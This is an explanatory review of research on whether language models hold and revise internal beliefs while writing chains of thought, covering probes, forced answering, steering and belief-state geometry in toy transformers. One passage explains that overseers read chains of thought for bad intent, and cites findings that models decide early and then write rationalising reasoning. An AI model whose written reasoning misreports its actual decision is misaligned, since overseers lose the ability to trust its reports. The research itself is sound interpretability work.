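# Whether language models track beliefs while they reason: what small models without reasoning training can show

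## What it means for a model to track a belief

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and a chat assistant is such a program set up to hold a conversation. Before it answers a question, the assistant often writes out some reasoning, called a *chain of thought*. On problems that take several steps, such as those in arithmetic and logic, models usually give more right answers when they write a chain of thought first. It is much less clear what happens inside the model as it writes. It may hold an internal estimate of the answer from the start and revise it line by line, as people often do, or it may have no estimate until the last line produces one.

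Suppose a model is asked a multiple-choice question. A shop has 7 boxes of 12 pens, sells 30 pens and spreads the rest evenly over 6 shelves. How many pens are on each shelf: (A) 9, (B) 14 or (C) 19? The model writes that 7 × 12 = 84, 84 − 30 = 54 and 54 ÷ 6 = 9, and chooses A. After the first step, its inner state might already favour 9, since the question contains everything needed to work that out. It might favour 14, the result of forgetting the sale, and shift to 9 a step later. Or it might represent the 84 and the coming subtraction, but nothing about the options. The written text would be the same in each case, so it can't show which of these happened.

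### Inside the model

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, neural networks that turn each token into a long list of numbers and pass the list through a stack of *layers*. Each layer brings in information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, and then a small network processes each token's list separately. The layer adds its results to the list, and this running sum is the *residual stream*. A token's list at one layer is an *activation*. Qwen3.5-4B has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), 32 layers, and 2,560 entries in each activation. The model uses the last token's final activation to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one, appends it and starts again.

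In this design, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The activations over the question do not change once the model begins to reason, so any answer readable from them cannot have come from the reasoning. The model carries information from one line to the next in the text or in the activations of earlier tokens, which later tokens can access through attention, so a belief, if the model has one, need not appear at every token.

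Training sets the parameters in stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text, and fine-tuning then makes it a usable assistant. *Reasoning training* is a further stage, usually done with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. Models trained this way, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, write long chains of thought in which they check their work and change their approach. Developers can also train a smaller model on the output of one that already reasons this way.

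The word "untrained" is ambiguous here. In the debate over beliefs, it usually means a pretrained or chat model that never had reasoning training. In research on reading activations, it often means a network with random weights, used as a control. The terms *model without reasoning training* and *randomly initialised model* distinguish the two. Some recent models let the user switch off their reasoning mode, which changes what they write but does not undo their reasoning training.

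### What the belief is about

In the pens problem, the most obvious thing for the model to have a belief about is its own upcoming answer. It can also have beliefs about the world the text describes, where the shop has 84 pens and then 54. If the owner leaves before the sale, the owner still believes there are 84 pens, so a model that follows the story has to keep track of both that belief and the actual number, 54. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024) looked for internal representations of the beliefs of oneself and others in 12 language models, and found that these representations were structured but sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

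A model could keep a perfect count of the pens and have no estimate of the answer, so showing that it tracks one thing does not show that it tracks another. The standard of correctness also differs: a count of pens is correct if it matches the number in the shop. The model's estimate of the owner's belief is correct if it matches what the owner believes, which depends on what the owner has seen. A belief about the coming answer is correct if it matches the answer the model goes on to give, even if that answer is wrong.

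### How researchers look for it

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares probing to brain imaging, where a similar classifier predicts from a scan what a person's brain is representing. If a probe beats a stated baseline on data it was not trained on, the information is *decodable*.

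*Forced answering* cuts the chain of thought short and makes the model answer immediately. *Resampling* lets the model continue from the same point many times and counts the answers it reaches. The two methods can give different results. A model stopped after "84" may have to guess, even if fifty continuations from there all reach 9 because the remaining arithmetic is easy. Resampling therefore measures how settled the outcome is, not whether the model has an estimate of it.

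*Steering* adds a vector to the model's activations while it generates text, to see whether its behaviour changes. It is the only one of these methods that alters the internal state directly.

### Present, revised and used

To track a belief, a model must represent it, update it in response to evidence or reasoning, and use it.

Decoding a preference from a model is not enough to show that the model tracks a belief. If a model leans towards option C on every question, that preference may be easy to decode, but it was there before the question and nothing in the question changes it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) discusses an argument that a state counts as a belief only if it can give way to strong counter-evidence. This seems to rule out beliefs in a finished model, because its parameters no longer change. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do update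 within a single run, even though they keep nothing of the update for the next one. A model might then have occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment, but lack dispositional ones, which persist in the background. Updating within a single run is enough for a model to track a belief through a chain of thought, since the whole chain takes place in one run.

How the belief ought to change is harder to say. The textbook rule is conditionalization. If E is everything one has just learned, the new probability of a hypothesis H should equal the old probability of H given E:

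P₁(H) = P₀(H | E)

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, cite the rule as the standard example of coherence over time, but leave open whether to require anything like it of a language model. The rule suits a detective story, where clues arrive from outside, but not the pens problem, where no new information arrives after the question. The answer, 9, follows from the question, so an ideal reasoner would give it probability 1 from the start. A real model's estimate, if it has one, changes because of the model's own calculation, which the rule does not cover. One can still require the estimate to change at sensible points. For example, a leaning towards 14 should fade once the model has written the subtraction.

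Use is the hardest of the three to establish. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied addition in successive versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Probes could recover the digits carried from column to column. Dalton then tried to change these carries, using pairs of problems in which flipping one carry should alter exactly one digit of the sum. Steering along the directions the probes found did not work. Swapping a learned part of the activations between the two problems produced the predicted sum in 1.6% of 64 pairs for an early version of the model and 12.5% for the final one. Replacing the activations outright never produced it. The carries are present, but it is unknown whether the model computes with what the probes read. Dalton notes that the interventions may be at fault.

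### Standards for calling it belief

Herrmann and Levinstein note that one can find out what people believe by offering them bets or paying them for accurate forecasts, but a language model cannot collect the money and may have no incentive to earn it. Its activations, however, can be fully inspected. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses when it produces text. They set four standards, which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

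*Accuracy* requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on subjects where the model should know the facts. This requirement is too easy to satisfy on its own. The two researchers had earlier tested a published truth probe that scored over 80% on common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

*Coherence* requires that the beliefs fit together logically and survive rephrasing. Many things other than a model's beliefs also meet this standard, such as what most Westerners believe. *Uniformity* requires that one decoding method work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is for the interpreter's benefit, since a model could track truth differently for each topic and just be very hard to read.

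Dalton's carries did not meet the *use* requirement. If a model uses its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry", pushing that representation towards falsehood should make the model stop recommending an umbrella to someone setting out in the rain.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four standards, using probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Their coherence was moderate. Training the probes on varied data produced truth directions that held across domains. These results are good evidence that large models have something like beliefs about whether statements are true. They are only partial evidence of tracking, because the four standards don't cover how beliefs should change over time. A model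 could meet all four and still have no estimate of its own answer halfway through a calculation.

Interpretationists reject the search for a tag. On their view a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer predicts well what it does, whatever its insides look like. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this into a measurement. They put 16 differently worded requests to each model about each of 500 cases, in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting social-science experiments. Some requests asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder then asked whether a single number z between 0 and 1, the supposed degree of belief, could account for all the replies. For a yes-or-no decision they assumed

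logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The chance of a yes then always rises with the belief. For the most capable models, z inferred from some of the replies ranked the others correctly 80 to 95% of the time. Weak models did much worse.

In a further test with two models, Smolin and Wilder sampled five stretches of reasoning about the same case and asked for a probability several times after each. Which reasoning the model had written accounted for about half of the variation in its replies, so the probability a model reports depends partly on its reasoning text. But this method requires interrupting the model, which may form its estimate only when asked. Detecting a state that nobody has asked about requires examining the model's internals.

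*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) argues that the word "belief" applies most naturally to a creature that can check whether a pot is full of water and act on what it finds. A plain chatbot cannot do that, and the word needs fewer caveats as a system gains vision, tools or a body. This is advice about language, so experiments can still test whether a model has an internal estimate, whether that estimate changes, and whether it affects the model's output, whatever the estimate is called.

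### Why it matters, and what is in dispute

Many people who work on AI safety hope to oversee models by reading their chains of thought for bad intentions or faulty logic. But if a model makes a decision early and keeps writing, its text is a poor guide to that decision. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found in *Therefore I am. I Think* that a probe could predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, sometimes before the model had written any reasoning. Steering against that early decision reversed it in 7 to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the model then often gave reasons for the new choice in its chain of thought.

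Other results fit the view that the belief comes early and the text follows. *MicroLens* (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter chat model a question whose answer was Canberra, and could read that word in the activations at the question mark, before the model had written any reasoning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that a forecasting model forced to answer immediately gave the same answer it usually reached by reasoning on 67% of questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found early answers in two large reasoning models on easy recall questions, though much less so on hard science questions. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) place the point where the model settles on an answer later, at a single sentence that is on average near the middle of the chain. The rest of the text, often full of hedging and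 rechecking, barely changes the answer.

The opposite view is that the model computes its answer by writing out the steps, and has no running belief for a probe to detect. The first probing experiments, on small chat models, suggested this. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also supports it. In that study, a 7-billion-parameter model counted whether a digit occurs an even or an odd number of times. The probe's accuracy stayed near chance (50%) until the model had counted the last digit, and then rose above 90%. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped a model after its first step and found that the right answer was already available in under 5% of the problems the model went on to solve.

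Current measurements may also be unable to distinguish these views. A chain of thought that weighs several candidates has to name them, and the activations just before a name must contain it, so a probe for the answer may only be detecting the next name. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained one probe for the next candidate and another for the final answer, and applied both at the token before a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, with its reasoning mode off, the next-candidate probe was right 97% of the time and the final-answer probe 22%, where chance was 19%. But in Qwen3-8B, with the reasoning mode on and general-knowledge questions, the final answer was far easier to decode than the next candidate. The model, task, positions and probe all differed between the two settings, and Han and colleagues do not claim to know which difference reversed the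 result.

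## Theory, and transformers trained on processes with known hidden states

It is hard to check whether a model has the correct beliefs partway through a chain of thought, because it is hard to say what those beliefs should be. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating text from a simple random process they designed. They can then calculate the correct belief after every token, train a small transformer to predict the text, and search its activations for that belief.

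### What a good predictor keeps track of

Suppose a machine prints a string of a's and b's and is always in one of two hidden states, A or B. It prints "a" with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B, and otherwise prints "b". After each letter, it switches states with probability 0.1. This is a *hidden Markov model*, a process with states that the reader never sees. The probabilities of moving to each state and of emitting each token are fixed and depend only on the current state.

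To predict the next letter, a reader needs the probability that the machine is in state A. Say this starts at 0.5 and the first letter is "a". Bayes' rule gives

P(A | a) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.727

The machine may now switch, so the probability that it is in A when it prints the next letter is 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682. The chance of another "a" is then 0.682 × 0.8 + 0.318 × 0.3 = 0.641, up from 0.55 at the start. A second "a" raises the probability of A to 0.851, and the possible switch lowers it to 0.781. If a "b" follows, the probability drops to 0.504, so one "b" almost cancels two a's.

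The probability of each hidden state depends on the order of the letters as well as their counts, because the more recent letter is better evidence about the present state. The probability that the process is in state A when it is about to emit the next letter is 0.404 after "ab" and 0.505 after "ba".

With more states, the same step is easier to write with matrices. Let η be the row of current probabilities, one per hidden state. For each token x, let T(x) be the table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a machine in state i prints x and moves to state j. After the reader sees x, the new probabilities are

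η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of x. In the example, T(a) has the rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.03, 0.27). Multiplying (0.5, 0.5) by this table gives (0.375, 0.175), and dividing by the sum, 0.55, gives (0.682, 0.318), as before.

The row η is the *belief state*. It contains everything in the past that is useful for prediction, so if two histories lead to the same belief state, each possible continuation has the same probability after both. Even a reader who knows the full table of probabilities still has to infer the machine's current state from the letters. Tracking that belief can take much more memory than running the machine, because the machine here has only two states, while the reader's probability can take any number of values.

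These results come from computational mechanics, a theory physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. In principle, the theory also covers ordinary language, because a hidden Markov model can produce any set of token sequences if it can have infinitely many states and change over time.

### Belief states in a toy transformer

The theory describes an ideal predictor, but a trained network might predict well in some other way. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tests this using a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three letters, one for each state. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05 each. It then prints the new state's letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other two letters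 with probability 0.075.

A belief over three states is a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and at the centre all three states are equally likely. The equivalent shape for any number of states is called a *simplex*. Each of the three letters moves the point by its own fixed rule. Because these rules apply repeatedly, the points for all possible strings form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller and smaller copies of itself. The transformer's training data contains only the strings of letters, not this pattern.

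Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a context of ten tokens. They then fitted a linear map from the activations a to the correct belief states b,

b ≈ Wa + c

choosing W and c to make the squared error as small as possible. The map recovered the fractal from the last layer in fine detail.

A linear map from 64 numbers has a lot of freedom, so fitting it might have been enough to produce the fractal. When the researchers shuffled the belief states, so that each activation was paired with the wrong point of the same fractal, the fitted map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked about equally well on the other 80%. The pattern was absent early in training and sharpened as the model's predictions improved, so the architecture alone did not produce it.

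In Mess3, belief states match next-token probabilities so closely that a model that tracked only the probabilities would look much the same as one that tracked beliefs. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are equal. Suppose a reader knows that a new triple has just begun and sees its first bit. Whether that bit is 0 or 1, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the third bit will equal the second if the first was 0, and will be its opposite if the first was 1. The two belief states therefore give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the token after it.

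The transformer distinguished such cases. Distances between the belief states recovered from its activations matched the distances between the correct belief states with an R² of 0.95 (R² is the share of the variation that a fit accounts for). They matched the distances between next-token predictions less well, with an R² of 0.31. The belief states could be read only from all four layers together, not from any single layer. The last layer has to produce only the next-token probabilities, so it can drop distinctions that do not affect them.

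This is strong evidence that next-token training can produce belief states, at least for processes with three to five hidden states. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the model computes them by Bayes' rule. They also cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the bit problem perfectly without representing its beliefs linearly, so the beliefs did not have to be linear in the activations.

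The match with the ideal is also inexact. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long, and the error of the linear map kept falling, roughly as a power law. In a single run ten times longer still, the error rose again and began to level off. A finite transformer cannot express the exact Bayesian belief, so it may settle on a close approximation.

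### How attention approximates the update

Bayes' rule works through a string one letter at a time, each belief depending on the one before. A transformer layer processes all positions at once, and attention can only add up contributions from earlier tokens. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a predictor could do under that restriction. It would start from the long-run probabilities of the states and add a separate correction for each token:

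belief now = P(state) + Σₛ [P(state | token s) − P(state)]

Each correction treats its token as the only one the reader has seen, and it shrinks with distance, because the state may have changed since. In the two-state machine, an "a" just read adds 0.182 to the probability of A. An "a" one place earlier adds 0.8 times as much, and so on back. For a run of a's, the sum compares with the Bayesian belief as follows:

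| Letters read | Bayesian belief in A | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.682 | 0.682 |
| aa | 0.781 | 0.827 |
| aaa | 0.824 | 0.944 |
| aaaa | 0.841 | 1.037 |

The sum overshoots because it doesn't account for what was already known from the earlier letters. By the fourth letter it is no longer a probability, so it needs a correction.

Piotrowski and colleagues found both the sum and the correction in one-layer transformers trained on variants of Mess3. Just after attention, the activations formed a fractal that closely matched the formula above but differed from the belief-state fractal. The small network after attention then stretched and compressed this fractal into nearly the same shape as the belief-state fractal.

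The formula also predicts how much attention each earlier token should get. If x is the chance of moving to each of the other two states, the weight should be multiplied by 1 − 3x for every step back, whatever the letters are, and the trained weights followed this pattern. When x is above 1/3, this factor is negative, so the corrections have to alternate in sign. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a model with one attention head should fail and a model with two should succeed, using one head for the positive corrections and the other for the negative ones. This is what happened in the trained models. A theory that correctly predicts when a network needs a second head explains more than one fitted to the results afterwards. However, the match was closest for letters of middling reliability, and the embeddings of the first two tokens had the opposite sign from the prediction.

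### Larger hidden worlds

The earliest well-known evidence for a learned hidden state came from a board game. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random games of Othello, given only as lists of moves such as E3. A move in Othello flips the opposing discs it encloses, so the list doesn't directly show who holds each square. The model's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The rate was 0.02% after training on data that excluded every game starting with one particular move of the four possible openings, so the model had not simply memorised games. A probe with one hidden layer recovered the contents of the squares from the model's activations with an error of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for a randomly initialised model. When Li and colleagues altered the activations so that the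 probe's output matched a different board, the model's predicted moves shifted to those legal on that board.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the Othello model represented each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Earlier linear probes for black and white discs had made errors on more than 20% of squares, which seemed to show that the board had no simple linear form. With the new labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. Adding the probe's directions to the activations changed the contents of a square in the model's representation. Measured against the legal moves on the altered board, the average number of errors in the model's predictions fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Late in the game, though, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier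 layer than the complete board, so it seems to have used some shortcut as well. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, also learned the layout of the board when trained on the game.

Othello is a special case of the theory in which the moves determine the board completely, so the belief state puts all its probability on one position. The theory explains why a model should track the board, but a simplex with a corner for every possible board would need vastly more dimensions than the 512 in the model's residual stream. Tracking the 64 squares separately takes only 128 dimensions, two for each square.

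Transformers seem to split up a hidden state in this way. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, into a single stream of 432 different tokens. Nothing in the tokens revealed that there were five parts. A joint belief over all five processes varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, whereas five separate beliefs vary in 10. After training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variation in the activations, and the result was similar in models wide enough to represent the joint belief. When random noise in the tokens made the parts interdependent, so that separate beliefs lost useful information, the models still learned the separate beliefs first. With heavy noise, they added more dimensions later in training.

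Language has far too many hidden variables for a model to hold one joint belief over all of them, so this makes the theory more plausible for large models. It also means a language model may represent many small beliefs but not the connections between them.

### Pretrained models and natural-looking text

Some of the same structure appears in models trained on ordinary text. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave long lists of random whole numbers from a bell curve to Llama-3.2-1B, a small pretrained model with about a billion parameters and no reasoning training. After about 100 numbers, its predictions matched the curve. Its estimates of the average and the spread lay along smooth, curved surfaces in the activations. The model also revised these estimates appropriately when the average jumped from 300 to 700 after a thousand numbers. Its estimate of the average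 followed quickly, while its estimate of the spread first increased and took about 300 tokens to come back down.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined how 12 pretrained models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters predict sequences from 75 hidden Markov models. The models had to infer each process from the sequence itself, and their predictions generally approached the ideal as the sequence grew. In Qwen-3-1.7B, a linear probe could recover the correct belief state almost perfectly from an early layer on. Replacing activations with those from another sequence moved the predictions accordingly, but for one group of processes this failed in the first few layers, even though the belief was already decodable there. Dai and colleagues also compared several methods the models might be using, and the internal quantities of one, a weighted summary of the last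 few tokens, had the strongest effect on the predictions. They conclude that the models approximate the ideal over a limited window rather than carrying a belief forward step by step.

A probe could also decode a belief state from OLMo-2-1B, which predicted less well, but replacing the model's activations did not produce the expected predictions. There was no sign that the model used this information, as with the carried digits that a probe could find in Dalton's study of addition.

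Number lists and strings of symbols are far from prose, but nobody knows the true hidden variables behind prose, so nobody can calculate the correct belief. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (August 2026), Jerpelea avoided this problem by adding a hidden variable to text written by a language model, Gemma-2-2B (the "teacher"). At every token, Jerpelea steered the teacher along one of eight unrelated directions from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks an activation down into a few active features from a large dictionary. The directions were arranged in a ring. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours, so each lasted about 20 tokens on average. The resulting text reads more or less normally.

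Jerpelea then trained a new transformer, the student, with 110 million parameters, on only the text of 400,000 such documents. An ideal observer who knows the ring's probabilities and the teacher's token probabilities under each direction can calculate the belief state exactly and name the active direction correctly 76.2% of the time. Jerpelea also trained two other students as controls. One was trained on text from the unsteered teacher, and the other on text made with the same eight directions, except that the active direction could jump to any of the other seven with equal probability.

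| Student | Fit to the ideal belief (R²) | Active direction named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the ring | 0.49 | 57.7% |
| Trained on random jumps | 0.41 | 52% |
| Trained on unsteered text | low | above chance |

All three rows are for probes on documents with the ring. The comparison with the student trained on random jumps matters most. Its training data contained the eight directions just as often but had no ring to learn, and it still reached most of the same fit. Much of what the probe reads is therefore information about what the last few tokens were like, which requires no knowledge of how the variable moves. The remaining 0.08 could come from such knowledge. As expected, this difference vanished at the start of each document, before the active direction first changed.

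The way the student arranged the eight values is better evidence that it had learned the ring. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each value, using only the opening stretches, so that traces of a neighbouring value could not create a ring by themselves. In one plane, the eight averages lay around a circle in the order of the ring. The true order fitted best of all 2,520 possible orders, while for both controls it ranked somewhere in the middle. The circle accounted for 38% of the variation between the averages, so most of the variation came from other differences. Jerpelea did not test whether the student uses the circle.

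Levinson (April 2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for belief states in Gemma-2-9B, a model that wasn't deliberately trained to have them. The method grouped the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma and looked for groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or a larger simplex. On a toy transformer with five known hidden variables, it found all five, with an average R² of 0.61. In Gemma, it found 13 candidate groups.

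A triangle can also appear when several features cover different parts of the same range of contexts. Levinson therefore required that the position inside the shape predict the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 candidates passed, and none of the three random groups that Levinson assembled did. But with only three random groups, all of them would fail nearly a quarter of the time even if random groups passed as often as the candidates.

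The most promising candidate seemed to represent grammatical person, with corners for "he" or "she", "I" and "you". Steering towards a corner produced matching text with an average score of 0.419, but random groups scored up to 0.358. An automatic grader could also hardly recognise the "you" corner, even in unsteered text. The candidate with the most consistent predictive advantage had no clear meaning. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, and it is much weaker than the evidence from toy transformers, where the correct belief is known.

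### From reading to writing

In all these experiments, the model reads data from an outside source, and each token is evidence about that source. In a chain of thought, the model writes the tokens itself. Suppose a transformer trained on the two-state machine writes its own string. If it samples an "a" and reads it back, the correct update raises its probability for state A from 0.5 to 0.682. But no machine produced the "a", so nothing is in state A, and the probability can only describe how the string is likely to continue.

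The same thing can happen in the pens problem. If the model writes 84 ÷ 6 without first subtracting 30, the right answer is still 9, but the text now leads to 14. A good predictor of text should expect 14, and belief-state theory covers only this expectation about the text. A model that was tracking the right answer should stay with 9, and perhaps go back and correct the line.

Written reasoning can also help a model in ways that a correct belief state does not. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested models that issue commands under rules that depend on earlier events. In its tests, Qwen3-8B broke the rules in 49% of cases without reasoning. Letting the model reason in writing cut this to 6%, while giving it an accurate table of the current state cut it only to 32%. The model still had to work out what the state implied for its next command, and it did this in its written reasoning.

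Even for a model that only reads, the theory gives little reason to expect a running belief about a distant answer. Next-token training rewards a belief only as far as it improves predictions. After "7 × 12 =", the next token is 84 whichever answer option is correct, so an early estimate of the final answer would not help. The estimate does help when the model has to predict the final answer, but by then the model can calculate it from the lines above. Mathematically, a recurrent network that predicts perfectly must carry forward everything relevant to the future, because it can use only its current state. A transformer can look back at the question through attention, and Shai and colleagues only hypothesize that the result extends to transformers.

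An early estimate of the answer would help next-token prediction more where the answer shapes the wording, as when someone writing a worked solution already knows the result and leads up to it. The gain per token may still be tiny. Jerpelea's planted variable supplied 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and it affected every token after the opening words of each document. After about five passes through 102 million tokens of such text, the student's activations still accounted for only half the variation in the ideal belief. Reasoning training rewards the final answer, and a theory of next-token prediction does not cover the effect of that reward.

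## Small chat models: looking for the coming answer in the middle of reasoning

Training on text does little to make a model carry an early estimate of a distant answer, but the theory does not rule one out. In *Measuring Beliefs of Language Models During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), Baram Sosis looked for such an estimate in five Qwen1.5 chat models, with 0.5, 1.8, 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The models were compressed to use less memory, and none had reasoning training.

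The questions were elementary maths problems from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. Sosis reduced each question to three answer options and put a few worked examples before it. In one problem, the model has to add 10 to 50, multiply the result by 100, divide by 50, and choose between (A) 110, (B) 120 and (C) 210. In its chain of thought, the model typically does one operation at a time, gets 6000 ÷ 50 = 120, and then chooses option B.

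| Model | Right without a chain of thought | Right with a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.6% | 45.8% |
| 1.8B | 34.9% | 79.3% |
| 4B | 42.0% | 88.2% |
| 7B | 41.7% | 83.3% |
| 14B | 49.3% | 81.2% |

Guessing would score 33.3%. With a chain, the two largest models scored lower than the 4B model because of how answers were marked. When a chain led to a number that was not among the options, the smaller models guessed, and some guesses were right. The larger models often answered "none of the above", which was marked wrong.

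### Three measurements on one chain

Each model first wrote a reference chain for every question, always choosing the most probable next token. Sosis split these chains into sentences and took two measurements at the end of each sentence. For resampling, the model wrote ten new continuations from that point, choosing tokens with some randomness. For forced answering, Sosis gave the model the sentences so far, followed by "The answer is", and recorded how it divided its probability between the options.

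For the third measurement, Sosis trained probes to predict which option the chain would end on from the residual stream activation at a single token. The probes read the middle layer of each model, which had worked best in early trials. Sosis left the letter of the chosen option out of the data but kept the line that calculates the number.

Together, the measurements put rough limits on how much information a model could hold about its coming answer. If continuations from the same point reach different answers, nothing in the model at that point can reliably predict the outcome, so resampling gives an upper limit. Forced answering probably gives a tighter upper limit, since it shows what the model can infer from the text so far. A probe gives a lower limit, because it may miss information that is there. Sosis warns that the forced-answering prompt takes the model far from the state it was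 in while writing, so its reply may be weak evidence about that state.

### A predictable outcome and poor guesses

When the reference chain was right, almost all new continuations were also right, whatever point they started from, except with the 0.5B model. When the reference chain was wrong, continuations from early points often reached the right answer, at least in the larger models. Continuations from later points usually did not, as the mistake was already in the text by then. Many of the errors were also predictable, since new chains tended to reach the same wrong answer even when they started from the beginning.

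Forced answers gave very different results. Even 60 to 80% of the way through a chain, the models barely did better than at the beginning. They became confident only at the very end, when the number was usually already written and they just had to match it to an option.

These two results are compatible. As in the pens problem, the outcome is predictable because the models calculate reliably, even if they have no estimate of it beforehand.

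*The Last Word Often Wins* describes a similar test on newer models, with no answer options to guess from. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B each solved 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and had to give an answer after each step of their own reasoning.

| Answer forced after | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Step 1 | 2% | 2% |
| Step 2 | 14% | 8% |
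| Step 3 | 27% | 14% |
| Step 4 | 24% | 16% |
| The whole chain | 56% | 49% |

Under 5% of the eventual right answers were available after the first step, but this figure is based on about four problems per model. The true rates could be as high as 9 or 10%, which would still be low. Accuracy rose more gradually here than in Sosis's experiment, perhaps partly because short problems are nearly finished after two or three steps.

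The same paper suggests why forced answers improve so sharply at the end of a chain. Its author gave models correct reasoning followed by a false final line of the form "the answer is X". Qwen2.5-7B repeated the false answer in 59 of 100 trials, while Qwen2.5-32B did so in one. A smaller model's answer at the end of a chain may therefore be copied from the text, so it is weak evidence of a belief that developed during the reasoning.

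Forced answering goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (2023), which found that models' reliance on the chain of thought varied greatly from task to task. Sosis also saw this variation in a brief trial on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, where a chain of thought hardly improves the models' accuracy. Their forced answers matched their final answers more often on these questions than on the maths problems.

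In *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues (2025) stopped a model partway through its reasoning on logic problems and asked how confident it was in the answer. They hoped to separate the parts of the chain that influence the answer from those that only sound plausible. However, a model might recognise that it is being tested and report whatever confidence seems appropriate. Probes avoid this problem because they read the activations while the model is writing normally.

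### What the probes found

For most of the chain, Sosis's probes gave each option a probability of about one third, whether or not the chain ended in the right answer. Near the end, the probability of the correct option rose above 90% in two peaks, one where the model calculated the number and one at the words "The answer is". The probes detected the answer as the model wrote it but could hardly predict it before then.

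Sosis summarised all three measurements with two distances. Let X be the measured probabilities of the three options. The first distance is how far X is from an even guess, U, and the second is how far it is from certainty about the option the chain finally chose:

D(X ‖ U) = log 3 − H(X), where H(X) = −Σ xᵢ log xᵢ

D(final ‖ X) = −log X(chosen option)

A model can move away from an even guess without getting closer to the answer it will give. With natural logarithms, an even guess among three options is at distance 0 from U and 1.10 from the final answer. If the model instead gives one option 80% and the other two 10% each, its distance from U rises to 0.46. Its distance from the final answer falls to 0.22 if the chain ends on the favoured option, but rises to 2.30 if it ends on one of the others.

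The probes' predictions were close to an even guess. The forced answers were clearly different from an even guess, but they were almost as far from the final answer as the probes' predictions, because the models were often confident in the wrong option. The resampled answers were close to the final answer.

All three measurements moved further from an even guess as the models got larger, except in the 0.5B model, which was an outlier. But the first measurement's distance from an even guess reflects only confidence, so the trend does not show that larger models were better at anticipating their answers, or that a belief was beginning to form that would be obvious in a much larger model.

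Sosis tried training the probes only on the ends of the chains, replacing the linear probe with a small neural network, and predicting the number instead of the option. These changes made little difference, and none revealed an early answer.

### A promising signal that came from letter bias

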